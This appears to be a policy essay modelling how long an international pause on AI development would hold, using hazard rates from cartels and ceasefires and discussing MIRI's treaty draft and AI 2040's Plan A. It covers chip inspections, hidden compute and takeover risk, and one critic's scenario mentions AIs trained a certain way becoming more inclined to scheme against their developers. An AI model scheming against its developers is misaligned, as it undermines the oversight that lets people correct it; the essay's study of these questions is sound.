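The compensation schemes dealt with members that sold more than their share. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer well over its quota at the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. An AI pause could similarly require a country that exceeded its limit on computing power to give up an equal amount the following year.

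If such a rule cut the hazard by 86%, an illustrative hazard of 0.2 a year would drop to 0.028, and a ten-year pause would hold for 8.7 years on average instead of 4.3. But the estimate is based on 32 endings, and the published statistics imply a 95% range for the hazard ratio of roughly 0.03 to 0.61. At the top of that range, the pause would hold for 5.8 years on average. It is also unclear how much the schemes achieved, because companies that trust one another find it easier to agree on compensation and might have stayed together without it.

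The same doubt applies to retaliation. Almost every cartel could threaten it, but only 19% carried it out, and those cartels may already have been in trouble, so the study doesn't show that a pause would be safer without penalties. It found no significant effect from monitoring, but four-fifths of the cartels exchanged sales data, which left few unmonitored cartels for comparison.

The number of members made no measurable difference, although smaller groups would seem likely to hold together better. Selection may again be the reason, since a large group that forms a cartel at all has probably found an unusual way of keeping order.

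Research on ceasefires faces a similar question about cause and effect. In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) used hazard analysis to study how long peace lasts after a war. Peace held longer after stronger agreements, particularly those with demilitarised zones, guarantees from outside powers, peacekeepers or joint commissions to settle disputes. The reason could be that enemies sign strong agreements when they already expect peace to last, so Fortna controlled for how decisive and costly the war had been, the two sides' relative strength and other influences on the chance of renewed fighting. The effect remained. These controls make that explanation less likely, but they cannot account for unmeasured differences. Connor, Metz and a co-author found that their results for cartels were sensitive to such differences, according to an abstract that Sokol posted under the title *The Determinants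 of Cartel Duration*.

The fear in a ceasefire is probably the closest to the fear in an AI pause, since each side worries that the other is using the quiet to prepare. But stopping a war spares both sides daily losses, while stopping AI training may mean giving up large profits. A hidden training run is also harder to detect than gunfire, which reveals a breach at once.

Like a pause among companies, a cartel is an agreement among a few rivals who have private information and no court to appeal to. Outsiders threaten both kinds of agreement. The vitamin B6 cartel gave up after Chinese producers raised their share of the market from 3% to 48% in two years. But a cartel makes its members richer while it lasts, whereas companies in a pause lose sales. Cartels could also tolerate some cheating, which was the main cause of only six of the 81 endings. A developer that cheats during a pause might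 gain a lead that its rivals never close. An AI pause could therefore easily have a higher hazard than 0.049, though governments could lower that hazard by enforcing the pause at home, which cartels could not ask them to do.

### An even chance of two hazards

Suppose a negotiator thinks a proposed pause is equally likely to be fragile, with a hazard of 0.5 a year, or durable, with a hazard of 0.02 a year. All three numbers are illustrative, though the two hazards have some precedent. The three historical pauses ended at a rate of 0.46 a year, and cheating and outside competition ended cartels at a rate of 0.02 a year.

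The correct method is to work out the expected holding time for each kind of pause and then average the results. The table compares this with the shortcut of averaging the two hazards and using 0.26. All its figures are in years.

| Nominal length | If fragile | If durable | Even chance of each | Using the average hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
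| 20 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 9.2 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 3.8 |
| No end date | 2.0 | 50.0 | 26.0 | 3.8 |

If each kind is equally likely, extending the pause from ten years to thirty adds almost seven years of expected delay. Using the average hazard instead gives only about three and a half months, which makes the longer demand look pointless.

The extra time comes almost entirely from the durable case, which is also the one that worries people who fear a pause might never end. If the pause is durable, the extension adds 13.5 years, and half of that, 6.75 years, counts toward the expected gain. If the pause is fragile, it has almost certainly collapsed before the tenth year, so the extension adds about five days.

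The shortcut fails because the chance of survival does not fall in a straight line as the hazard rises. Raising the hazard from 0.02 to 0.26 cuts the chance of lasting ten years from 82% to 7%, so raising it from 0.26 to 0.5 can lower that chance by at most another 7 points. A pause equally likely to have a hazard of 0.02 or 0.5 therefore has a 41% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 7% for a pause with a hazard of exactly 0.26. The survival curve for any mixture of constant hazards never lies below the curve for the average hazard, so the shortcut always underestimates the expected holding time.

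As a rough estimate, extending this pause from ten years to thirty adds about 13.5 years multiplied by the chance that the pause is durable. A 10% chance adds 16 months, and the gain falls below a year only if the chance is less than about 7%.

### Why the measured risk falls

The next table follows 1,000 pauses, half of them fragile and half durable.

| Years held | Fragile pauses left | Durable pauses left | Share durable | Hazard for the whole group |
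|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 303 | 490 | 62% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 112 | 471 | 81% | 0.11 |
| 5 | 41 | 452 | 92% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 3 | 409 | 99% | 0.02 |

The hazard for the group falls by more than 90% in ten years, although no single pause becomes safer, because the fragile pauses fail early and those that remain are mostly durable. To an observer who could not tell the two kinds apart, pauses would seem to grow more stable with age.

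A falling hazard in a record of past agreements can therefore have two explanations. Each agreement may become more stable with age, or the weak agreements may collapse early and leave the strong ones. The expected holding time is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the survival curve. But the explanation matters to a government trying to strengthen its own pause. If the hazard falls only because weak agreements collapse early, a fragile pause that gets through its third year is as fragile as before, and only a change in its terms or circumstances will help.

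Sorting can also hide a real rise in risk. If every agreement weakened with age but some began much weaker than others, the group's hazard could still fall because the weakest would end early. The cartels' apparent drop in risk after ten years is therefore poor evidence that any one cartel became safer as it aged.

Sorting may also partly explain why the hazard for AI agents falls during a task. An agent that has survived the first hour of a task is more likely to be working on one it can do. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* puts the Weibull shape k at about 0.6.

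The effect does not depend on there being exactly two kinds of pause. A negotiator might think that the hazard could take any positive value, with low values more likely than high ones and an average of 0.2 a year. If those beliefs follow an exponential curve, averaging over all the possible hazards gives

S(t) = 1/(1 + 0.2t) and H(L) = 5 ln(1 + 0.2L).

A ten-year pause would then hold for 5.5 years on average and a twenty-year pause for 8.0. The second decade adds two and a half years, compared with seven months when the hazard is known to be 0.2. Expected holding time keeps growing without limit, though ever more slowly, as the nominal length increases. This last result is somewhat suspect because it depends on the small chance that the hazard is extremely close to zero, which no record of past agreements could confirm.

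### When saturation returns

Uncertainty about the hazard makes a longer pause valuable only if some of the plausible hazards are low. Suppose the negotiator thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7 a year. A ten-year pause would hold for 2.30 years on average and a thirty-year pause for 2.38. Despite the negotiator's uncertainty, the extra twenty years add only one month, because a pause is unlikely to last ten years at either hazard.

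A steep rise in risk has much the same effect. This case keeps the original even chance, but the durable pause's hazard starts at 0.02 and doubles every three years, perhaps because hidden projects need less and less computing power. The durable pause then has a 46% chance of lasting ten years and a 7% chance of lasting fifteen. Extending the nominal length from ten years to thirty adds eight months of expected delay instead of almost seven years, and almost none of that gain comes after year 17.

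## The six-month letter, the decades-long ban and the cost of asking for more

Companies and governments react to the length of a proposed pause, so asking for a longer one can change the risk that it collapses as well as the date it ends. Two well-known proposals call for pauses at opposite ends of the range.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's best model. Thousands of people signed the letter, including AI scientists and business leaders. The companies did not stop, and OpenAI's first pause over safety came more than three years later.

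If the companies had agreed, the pause would probably have run its full term. At an illustrative hazard of 0.2 a year, a six-month pause has a 90% chance of reaching its end and lasts 5.7 months on average. It might still have delayed AI development very little. Astral Codex Ten reported at the time that critics expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. The organisers of a debate on pausing AI that year could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter.

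### A ban with no end date

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, went to the other extreme. Its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), potentially for decades. MIRI regards superintelligence built with today's methods as a threat to human survival. Lifland calls the draft Plan S and names it alongside Plan A as a possible basis for an international slowdown.

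The agreement would have unlimited duration. Its members would review it every three years, but it would continue unchanged unless the United States and China both consented to amend it. Its chance of surviving would therefore not drop suddenly at renewal dates, as it would for a pause that members must keep renewing. MIRI's researchers suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of success, experts would have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence, and a single project under worldwide monitoring would have to be ready to proceed carefully.

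A country could leave, with 12 months' notice, if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months it would have to give up or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This addresses the risk that it might use the notice period to prepare a training run. If it later worked towards superintelligence, it could face sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres.

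A government determined to leave might keep its chips and accept the consequences. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and building nuclear weapons. They mention stronger measures the parties could add, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

Inspectors would verify the halt by counting and watching chips. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The United States and China would each run their own intelligence checks, and a country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. But both governments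 would have to approve each surprise inspection, so either could block one on its own territory, although a refusal would look suspicious.

The draft also bans research that would make AI training more efficient. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued during the halt, the size of cluster that inspectors had to watch would shrink just as fast, from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years (ln 16/ln 3). No tolerable inspection system could keep up for long, so the agreement depends on stopping the research, which is much harder to see than a data centre and would have to be uncovered through interviews, intelligence work and protected whistleblowers.

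Progress could also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own, and MIRI's researchers say another such advance might come with little warning. A new kind of AI that needed few chips would undermine chip inspections. The researchers thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but expected it to become less effective as AI advanced and chips spread. They also saw no political will for it yet.

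### When the demand raises the risk

Demanding a pause that lasts decades could make it more fragile. A company that could wait out a two-year pause might spend heavily on lobbying against a twenty-year one. A government that doubted its rivals would comply for that long might sign the agreement but hide some chips as insurance, and its rivals might find them.

To include such reactions, write S(t; L) for the chance that a pause with nominal length L is still holding at time t. The expected holding time is still the area under the survival curve,

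H(L) = ∫₀ᴸ S(t; L) dt,

but a change in L now moves the whole curve as well as its right-hand edge. For each unit of added length, a slightly longer demand adds

H′(L) = S(L; L) + ∫₀ᴸ ∂S(t; L)/∂L dt.

The first term is the strip at the end, which was the whole gain when the demand did not affect the risk. The second is the change in the chance of survival, added up over all the earlier years. If demanding a longer pause makes it more fragile, the second term is negative and can outweigh the first.

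As an illustration, let each pause have a constant hazard of

h = 0.05 + 0.01L

a year, so that each extra year demanded raises the hazard by 0.01. The last two columns of the table split the effect of asking for one more month into the time gained at the end and the time lost because the pause is more likely to collapse before then.

| Nominal length (years) | Hazard a year | Chance of running full term | Expected holding time (years) | Gained at the end (days) | Lost earlier (days) |
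|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 61% | 3.93 | 18.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 22% | 5.18 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 5% | 4.75 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.7% | 3.97 | 0.2 | 4.7 |
| 30 | 0.35 | Almost 0 | 2.86 | Almost 0 | 2.5 |

The expected holding time peaks at a nominal length of about 10.4 years and then falls. A negotiator who asks for twenty years can expect about as much time as one who asks for five. Going from ten years to twenty shortens the expected holding time by more than 14 months, whereas it would have added nearly 14 months if the hazard had stayed at 0.15.

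The exact peak depends on invented numbers, but near saturation a longer pause always adds so little expected delay that even a slight rise in the hazard cancels the gain. For a ten-year pause with a hazard of 0.2, doubling the length adds seven months to the expected delay if the hazard stays the same. That gain disappears if the longer demand raises the hazard to 0.229, which increases the yearly risk of collapse from 18% to 20.5%. Nobody can forecast the risk of an AI pause collapsing that precisely, so nobody could be confident that the longer demand would help.

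Short pauses can tolerate a much larger rise in the risk of collapse when they are lengthened. At the same starting hazard of 0.2, doubling a one-year pause adds to its expected holding time unless the yearly risk of collapse rises from 18% to more than about 60%. A campaigner who is offered six months or a year therefore has good reason to ask for more, even if the request makes the pause noticeably less stable.

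### Demands that nobody adopts

A demand can also fail before the pause begins. If Q(L) is the chance that the parties adopt a pause of length L, the expected holding time counting refusals is

Q(L) × H(L).

When the hazard is constant and does not depend on the demand, doubling the length multiplies H by 1 + S(L), so doubling helps only if the chance of adoption falls by a smaller factor. For the ten-year pause at h = 0.2 the factor is 1.135, so a negotiator with an even chance of getting ten years should not ask for twenty if that would cut the chance below 44%. For a six-month pause at the same hazard the factor is 1.90, so asking for a year would be a mistake only if it cut the chance from 50% to below about 26%.

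The two effects can act together. Suppose, for illustration, that the parties have a 60% chance of adopting a five-year pause, a 40% chance of adopting a ten-year pause and a 15% chance of adopting a twenty-year pause. With the hazards in the table, the expected holding times are 2.4, 2.1 and 0.6 years. Asking for five years therefore gives the longest expected holding time, although asking for ten would if adoption were certain.

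The 2023 letter shows that a modest demand isn't necessarily easy to win. Six months was a tiny fraction of what MIRI wants, and the companies still did not stop. Each may have feared that its rivals would continue. Lukewarm support may also have hurt the letter's chances, since few people will fight hard for a pause they think is too short to achieve anything. For very short pauses, asking for more time might raise the chance of adoption.

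Negotiators who are refused a twenty-year pause may still settle for ten, in which case Q(L) × H(L) understates the value of asking for twenty. A short pause can also make a longer one easier to negotiate. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. MIRI's researchers describe a gradual route to their full ban, starting with a joint declaration and exchanges of information between the United States and China.

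### Why an open-ended ban might last longer

The formula 0.05 + 0.01L cannot be right for very long demands, because it implies that a ban with no end date would collapse immediately. If the hazard followed the formula up to 0.2 and then levelled off, an open-ended ban would hold for five years on average, about two months less than the best fixed-term ban would. A hazard that rises at first therefore does not by itself make MIRI's unlimited duration a mistake.

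A pause might also be less likely to collapse at any given time if it is meant to last longer. A company that expects to resume training in two years has good reason to keep its researchers, buy chips and plan its next model. Governments would prepare too, and as the end date approached, they might suspect each other of starting early. Khrushchev objected to a one-year halt to nuclear tests on similar grounds. If the pause had no end date, companies and governments would have to spend more to stay prepared and could expect less in return.

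Investors might leave as well. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026), who opposes a pause, argues that rapidly growing investment has driven much of AI's recent progress and would be hard to restart once it lost momentum. A pause would then probably lead to an "AI winter", a slump in funding and interest during which the field would advance only through steadily improving computers. For wolajacy this is a reason not to pause, but someone who wants a long delay could welcome it.

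If an open-ended ban did cause such a slump, the effective delay could be longer than the pause, because companies would have to raise money, hire researchers and order chips before they could return to their old pace. In Gan's model of a single company, where the stock of chips keeps growing, the effective delay is shorter than the pause.

A longer demand would be much more valuable if it also lowered the hazard modestly. If asking for twenty years instead of ten lowered the hazard from 0.2 to 0.15, the expected holding time would rise from 4.32 years to 6.33. The second decade would then add two years, instead of the seven months it would add if the hazard stayed at 0.2. The second term of H′(L) is positive in this case, so the usual rule that each added year is worth no more than the one before it doesn't apply.

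Supporters could also strengthen a pause while it holds. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) describes a global pause that would hopefully last for decades, and suggests using some of that time to "fortify" it so that it can last indefinitely. A longer pause would give the benefits of this work more time to make up for the effort.

We can only guess whether asking for a longer pause makes it more or less likely to collapse at any given time, and the answer may change during the pause. Companies with half-built data centres might fight an open-ended ban hardest in its first years, before their investors had given up. Even if private investors left, that would do little to stop a government that wanted advanced AI for its armed forces and could pay for it from taxes.

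### The fear that a pause would never end

Some critics worry more that a pause would last too long than that it would collapse. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 debate, pointed to supposedly temporary halts that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests, and to regulators so strict that they nearly stopped the construction of nuclear power plants. Germany's government suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and most of them never restarted. According to Astral Codex Ten, Barnett thought an indefinite AI pause would either collapse, with a dangerous jump in capabilities, or need ever harsher international pressure to survive.

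In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also warns that a brief moratorium could become permanent. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence might cure disease and reverse ageing. Never building it would leave everyone now alive with an ordinary lifespan. wolajacy considers that outcome worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) finds this fear baffling, though she says she may be missing something. She argues that forever is a long time, and that people are unlikely to forget AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the worriers to someone on fire who refuses help in case they can never get warm again. They seem to her to trust their own generation to act sensibly while expecting almost nothing from later ones.

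The survival model can narrow this disagreement a little. A ban with a hazard of 0.2 a year has about one chance in 22,000 of lasting fifty years, while a ban with a hazard of 0.02 has a 37% chance. Someone who is sure that a pause would be fragile has no reason to fear that it would be permanent. Someone who thinks each hazard is equally likely should put the probability of a fifty-year ban at about 18%, and can reasonably worry about both collapse and permanence.

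The hazard in this calculation must include both a breakdown of the pause and a deliberate decision to restart. KatjaGrace in effect expects that decision to come fairly soon once restarting makes sense, whereas Barnett's examples suggest that it may never come. But those examples involve technologies with substitutes. Countries that stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground could test them underground, and countries that stopped building nuclear plants could burn coal and gas. If nothing could replace advanced AI, the pressure to restart would be stronger.

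MIRI's draft gives some grounds for Barnett's concern. Lifting the ban would presumably require an amendment, so either the United States or China could keep it in force after the other had concluded that superintelligence was safe to build. The country that wanted to build could still withdraw, but it would lose its chips. A fixed end date would reduce this danger, although the parties could postpone that date, as the naval powers did in 1930.

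Astral Codex Ten guessed that even a total stop would last only a few decades, because ordinary laptops would eventually be powerful enough to train advanced AI. The same post says a stop might last longer than that, since people a century ago would not have believed that California could almost stop building houses.

Bostrom also calculates how long a delay would be worthwhile for people already alive. Everyone in the model faces a yearly risk of death m₀ until superintelligence arrives and a much lower risk m₁ after a successful launch. The chance P that the launch kills everyone falls as safety work advances. If P falls at a constant proportional rate r, life expectancy is highest when the launch comes at the point where

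P = (m₀ − m₁)/(r + m₀).

Another year of safety work saves more expected life than is lost to deaths during the wait, but only until then.

Bostrom assumes that people would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. With an illustrative starting risk of 50%, the best delay is about three years if the rate of safety progress, r, is 1 a year, nine and a half years if r is 0.1, and no delay at all if r is 0.02. The middle rate gives the longest delay because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, while very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that would occur during the wait. Across a wide range of assumptions, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years.

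This result leaves out everyone not yet born. In a note posted with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says the paper does not consider how to minimise extinction risk for its own sake, and that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. His earlier work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely.

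### Using the time well

It may be easier to manage a pause well than to make it much longer. If the pause begins when AI systems can already do most of the safety research, progress will depend on which systems people dare to use and how well they can check the results. Good managers might then get several times as much done in a month as average ones, whereas making a pause several times longer could take enormous political effort.

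This argument is stronger when lengthening a pause adds little to the time it is expected to hold. At a hazard of 0.2, a three-year pause holds on average 2.5 times as long as a one-year pause, a ten-year pause 4.8 times as long and a ban with no end date 5.5 times as long. If good management made each month of a one-year pause six times as productive, no increase in length could match it at that hazard. The argument is weaker when pauses are more durable. At a hazard of 0.05, a ban with no end date holds on average about 20 times as long as a one-year pause.

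MIRI's researchers doubt that even a well-managed short pause would be enough, because the first AI systems able to help might not solve the hardest alignment problems quickly, or might not be trustworthy enough to use. They accept that a sufficiently cautious developer might succeed this way, but call it an irresponsible gamble. If the research fails and catastrophe follows the restart, a three-year pause will still have given everyone two more years than a one-year pause.

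The best length also depends on how much uninterrupted time safety work needs. If it needs A unbroken years, a pause with a nominal length below A is too short, and a longer one succeeds with probability S(A), the chance that it holds for at least A years. With a hazard of 0.05 + 0.01L and A = 8, asking for eight years gives a 35% chance of success, asking for ten gives 30%, and asking for twenty gives 14%, even though ten years has the longest expected holding time of the three. In Bostrom's model, where the risk falls fastest at first, expected holding time overstates the value of a long pause.

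## Plan A in AI 2040 and the chance that the deal breaks down

Negotiators who expect an agreement to eventually fail can also change what happens while it lasts. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, describes Plan A, a deal between the United States and China under which AI keeps improving, but slowly. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from around 2030 to 2040.

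*AI 2040* recommends Plan A but does not predict it. Five of its six authors put the chance of Plan A at between 3% and 15%, as Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?*. All five think the most likely path is Plan D, a race at nearly full speed, and give it a chance of between 25% and 50%.

### A slow climb between two pauses

In the scenario, the two governments reach their agreement in 2029. At first, companies are allowed to run their existing models but not to train new ones. Owners of large data centres and chip factories declare what they have bought and sold, and each government sends inspectors to the other's country. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power.

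Training resumes in 2030 under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. Companies have to publish almost all their research, so dozens of them catch up with the leaders. In 2035, when the best AIs match top human experts in every field, the countries pause again. For about five years they keep these AIs in heavily guarded data centres and use them for alignment research. Development towards superintelligence resumes in 2040.

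So only about half of the deal is strictly a pause, and the rest is a slowdown. The survival model still applies if the collapse time T is when the deal breaks down.

### How the deal could end

Politics could end the deal even if nobody cheats. Astral Codex Ten cites the example of New START, which was suspended in 2023 over the war in Ukraine and expired in 2026.

The deal could also break down if a government cheats. Astral Codex Ten assumes that a determined government could hide 1.5% of its computing power, and reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In one branch of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a covert Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. An author explained in the discussion of the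 scenario that a secret project would take so long because progress depends heavily on computing power, and the deal is meant to keep it that way. Regulators hold back research on better algorithms and let companies improve their models mainly by using more chips, because a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm.

The main safeguard against a breakdown is a threat to destroy chips. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival's forces could easily reach them. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy the chips to keep them out of American hands. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan, also mentions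 kill switches that each country would hold over the other's new chips.

This threat matters a great deal because the world's AI computing power grows 300-fold in the scenario between 2029 and 2034. In Gan's model, quadrupling compute doubles research speed, so a race that restarted with all the new chips would run about 17 times as fast as one in 2029. AI 2040 puts the time from automated coding to superintelligence at about a year in a full-speed race, which would shrink to about three weeks at 17 times the speed. Other bottlenecks would surely appear before then, but governments would still have very little time to negotiate a new deal if the chips were intact when the old one collapsed.

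Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the threat itself could make the deal collapse. Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike reduce the pressure to shoot early, but data centres within the rival's reach are valuable and exposed. This gives each side a reason to seize or destroy them first and makes a false alarm dangerous.

Friedman also doubts that inspections could keep the deal in place. They can reveal a violation, but they give neither government a reason to stay in the deal once its leaders or its relative power has changed. The deal lets Chinese companies catch up, which Beijing would like but which might lead Washington to reject it.

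### How long the deal would stay intact

Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, estimates a roughly 35% to 40% risk that the deal declines within five years, with wide error bars. About half of that is the risk that the deal dissolves, and the other half is the risk that it survives but loses much of its effect. Friedman reports that the project's analysis puts the combined risk over ten years at roughly 48%.

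These estimates give two points on a survival curve. The table uses 37.5%, the middle of Lifland's range, for the first five years.

| Years since the deal began | Chance that it is intact | Average hazard over the previous five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 5 | 62.5% | 0.094 a year |
| 10 | 52% | 0.037 a year |

If the hazard is constant within each five-year period, the deal stays intact for an average of 4.0 years in the first period and 2.9 in the second, for a total of 6.8 years out of ten. Without that assumption, any survival curve through these points gives an average between 5.7 and 8.1 years.

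The 6.8-year average leaves out any benefit from a weakened deal. If half of the declining deals survive at half strength, the average rises to the equivalent of 7.6 fully effective years.

The risk falls sharply in the second five years. A deal that is intact after five years has a 17% chance of declining in the next five. A constant hazard of 0.094 would raise the ten-year risk to 61%. Part of the drop may come from combining one author's estimate with the project's, but a drop would also make sense if the deal's strength were uncertain at the start, because weak versions would fail early and leave the strong ones, as with the fragile and durable pauses.

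The deal could also become less likely to break down over time. Lifland expects better AIs to help develop technology that stabilises it, and AI 2040 hopes for reliable lie detectors and ways to monitor data centres without exposing secrets. But the blog Bayesian Investor expects AI's ability to enforce agreements to be pretty weak when Plan A needs it. The reason the risk falls matters when comparing Plan A with a full halt. If it falls because weak deals fail early, a halt would benefit just as much, but a halt would have to do without technology that only better AIs can supply.

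### Why the plan aims to finish in ten years

Extending Plan A beyond ten years would still add to the time it can be expected to hold, despite the chance of collapse. The deal has a 52% chance of being intact after ten years, so each further year of nominal length would add about half a year of expected holding time. Extending it to twenty years would add 4.4 expected years if the annual hazard of collapse stayed at 0.037.

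AI 2040 favors finishing sooner because Plan A, unlike an open-ended halt, aims for reliably aligned AIs, which would make a later breakdown much less dangerous. Astral Codex Ten explains that governments would give these AIs the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while people continued to decide policy. The AIs could then take until 2100 to make superintelligence safe if they needed to.

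The deal therefore needs to last until alignment is good enough for this handover. The chance that it does is 52% if the alignment work takes ten years, 43% if it takes fifteen and 36% if it takes twenty, again assuming that the hazard stays at 0.037.

This also gives a rough test for whether to wait. A government whose deal is intact in year ten faces a yearly risk of decline of about 3.6%. Even if decline meant certain disaster, another year of work would be worthwhile if it made a safe handover at least four percentage points more likely. AI 2040's authors told a reader that if alignment took longer than expected, the scenario would be similar but stretched over more years.

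### What a breakdown would leave behind

Lifland's main argument for Plan A is that it would accomplish more than a full halt if the deal failed. If a full halt collapses after three years, the world has gained three years, but safety researchers have had only the old AIs to help them. If Plan A collapses after three years, researchers have had better AIs to work with and study, and officials may have used them to make better decisions. For a given amount of time, Lifland prefers to let capabilities rise as long as people can be highly confident that each step is safe.

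The project's numbers imply that even a failed deal would be worth a lot. Lifland gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, according to Hamamoto, although the deal has only a 52% chance of staying intact for ten years. Even if every intact deal prevented a takeover, the failed ones would have to prevent it in at least 42% of cases to reach 72% overall:

(0.72 − 0.52)/0.48 ≈ 0.42.

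Lifland's figure for Plan D, in which nobody slows down, is 25%. The comparison is rough because the estimates may rest on different assumptions. But anyone who accepts both the 72% and the 48% must believe that a Plan A deal that breaks down is much better than no deal.

A failed Plan A would also leave AI closer to a dangerous level than a failed halt would. If a full halt began in 2029 and collapsed six years later, the race to superintelligence would resume where it stood in 2029, one to two years from its end. If Plan A began and collapsed in those same years, the race would resume only a few months from its end, because the best AIs would already match top human experts.

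Plan A therefore gives up one to two years of effective delay in exchange for everything researchers can do with better AIs. That seems a small loss for a deal that has held for six years. But the time left to repair a broken deal shrinks from more than a year to a few months, or less if the new chips survive. There would also be more competitors. One reader of the scenario pointed out that after years of published research, dozens of companies instead of a few might be able to build superintelligence.

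### The case for stopping completely

AI 2040 also includes Plan S, which halts frontier development for at least a few years and perhaps indefinitely, much as MIRI's draft treaty would. AI 2040 is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might be better than Plan A, but recommends Plan A mainly because it expects a shutdown deal to break down. Hamamoto quotes it as saying that even a well-run shutdown "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so".

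If "plausibly" means even odds over ten years, the hazard is 0.069 a year, almost the same as the average of 0.065 implied by the 48% risk for Plan A. But Lifland guesses that a halt would be more fragile, because it would lack the stabilising technology that better AIs could provide. Lifland is not confident of this and notes that AI progress could be destabilising in other ways.

Defenders of a full halt accept that breakdown is a serious problem and want people to work on it during the halt. They deny that moving closer to dangerous capabilities helps. Two governments can easily recognise the line between training new AI and training none. Once they allow some training, each further step is a matter of judgement. The deal then has no obvious stopping point, which may make it easier to erode.

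A critic in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* imagined how a deal could lose much of its effect without anyone leaving it, the kind of decline that makes up half of Lifland's estimate. In the scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a dataset that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the AI also seems smarter. The American regulator has only 200 staff, and some are busy with complaints that an ocean data centre harms fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that AIs trained this way may be more inclined to scheme against their developers. Another month passes before the regulator asks the president to get the method withdrawn. The president has little time, and has to convince other leaders that the United States would go to war over a score on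 a technical test. The leaders meet and reach an agreement, but the critic doubts that rules enforced this way could slow progress by more than half.

Lifland agrees that the first phase of a halt is simpler and harder to get wrong. Under Plan A, someone is more likely to misjudge an AI and let development go too fast. But a halt that is meant to end will eventually require the same judgements. Lifland's preferred version of Plan S stops progress for at least three to five years, then lets it resume at a much slower pace than under Plan A.

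The two sides also disagree about whether better AIs would speed up the right kind of research. Some defenders of a halt think the main obstacle to alignment is work that AIs don't do well and won't do well soon. If they are right, the extra years of work with expert-level AIs would be worth much less than AI 2040 suggests.

### Making a collapse less dangerous

Another reader suggested a halt in which the United States, China and their allies would destroy many of the existing AI chips, along with the factories that make advanced chips and the machines inside them. The reader expected that if the agreement later collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train cutting-edge AIs again, and they could use that time to revive the agreement.

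The effective delay would then be much longer than the agreement itself. If the agreement lasts, say, five years on average and rebuilding takes 10 to 20, the average delay is 15 to 25 years. This assumes that the parties finish the destruction before the agreement fails, but another reader thought that shutting down the chipmaking machines would probably take years.

China's attempt to build its own advanced chipmaking machines gives some idea of how long rebuilding might take. It began around 2019, according to a reader who cited press reports, and a team that included former engineers of the Dutch manufacturer ASML completed a prototype in 2025. The government wanted the machine to produce working chips by 2028. That suggests the work takes nearly a decade for a country with plenty of money and access to people who had worked on the original machines. A country that had kept its experts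 and drawings might be faster.

One of the scenario's authors replied that this plan might be as good as Plan A or better, but raised the problem of hidden chips. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little, because everyone else would have far more. In a world that had destroyed its chip industry, the same project might be decisive, because it could improve its algorithms for years while negotiators argued about how to restart AI development. The reader answered that chips wear out after about five years, that spies would probably discover the project, and that countries willing to destroy their own factories would be willing to bomb it.

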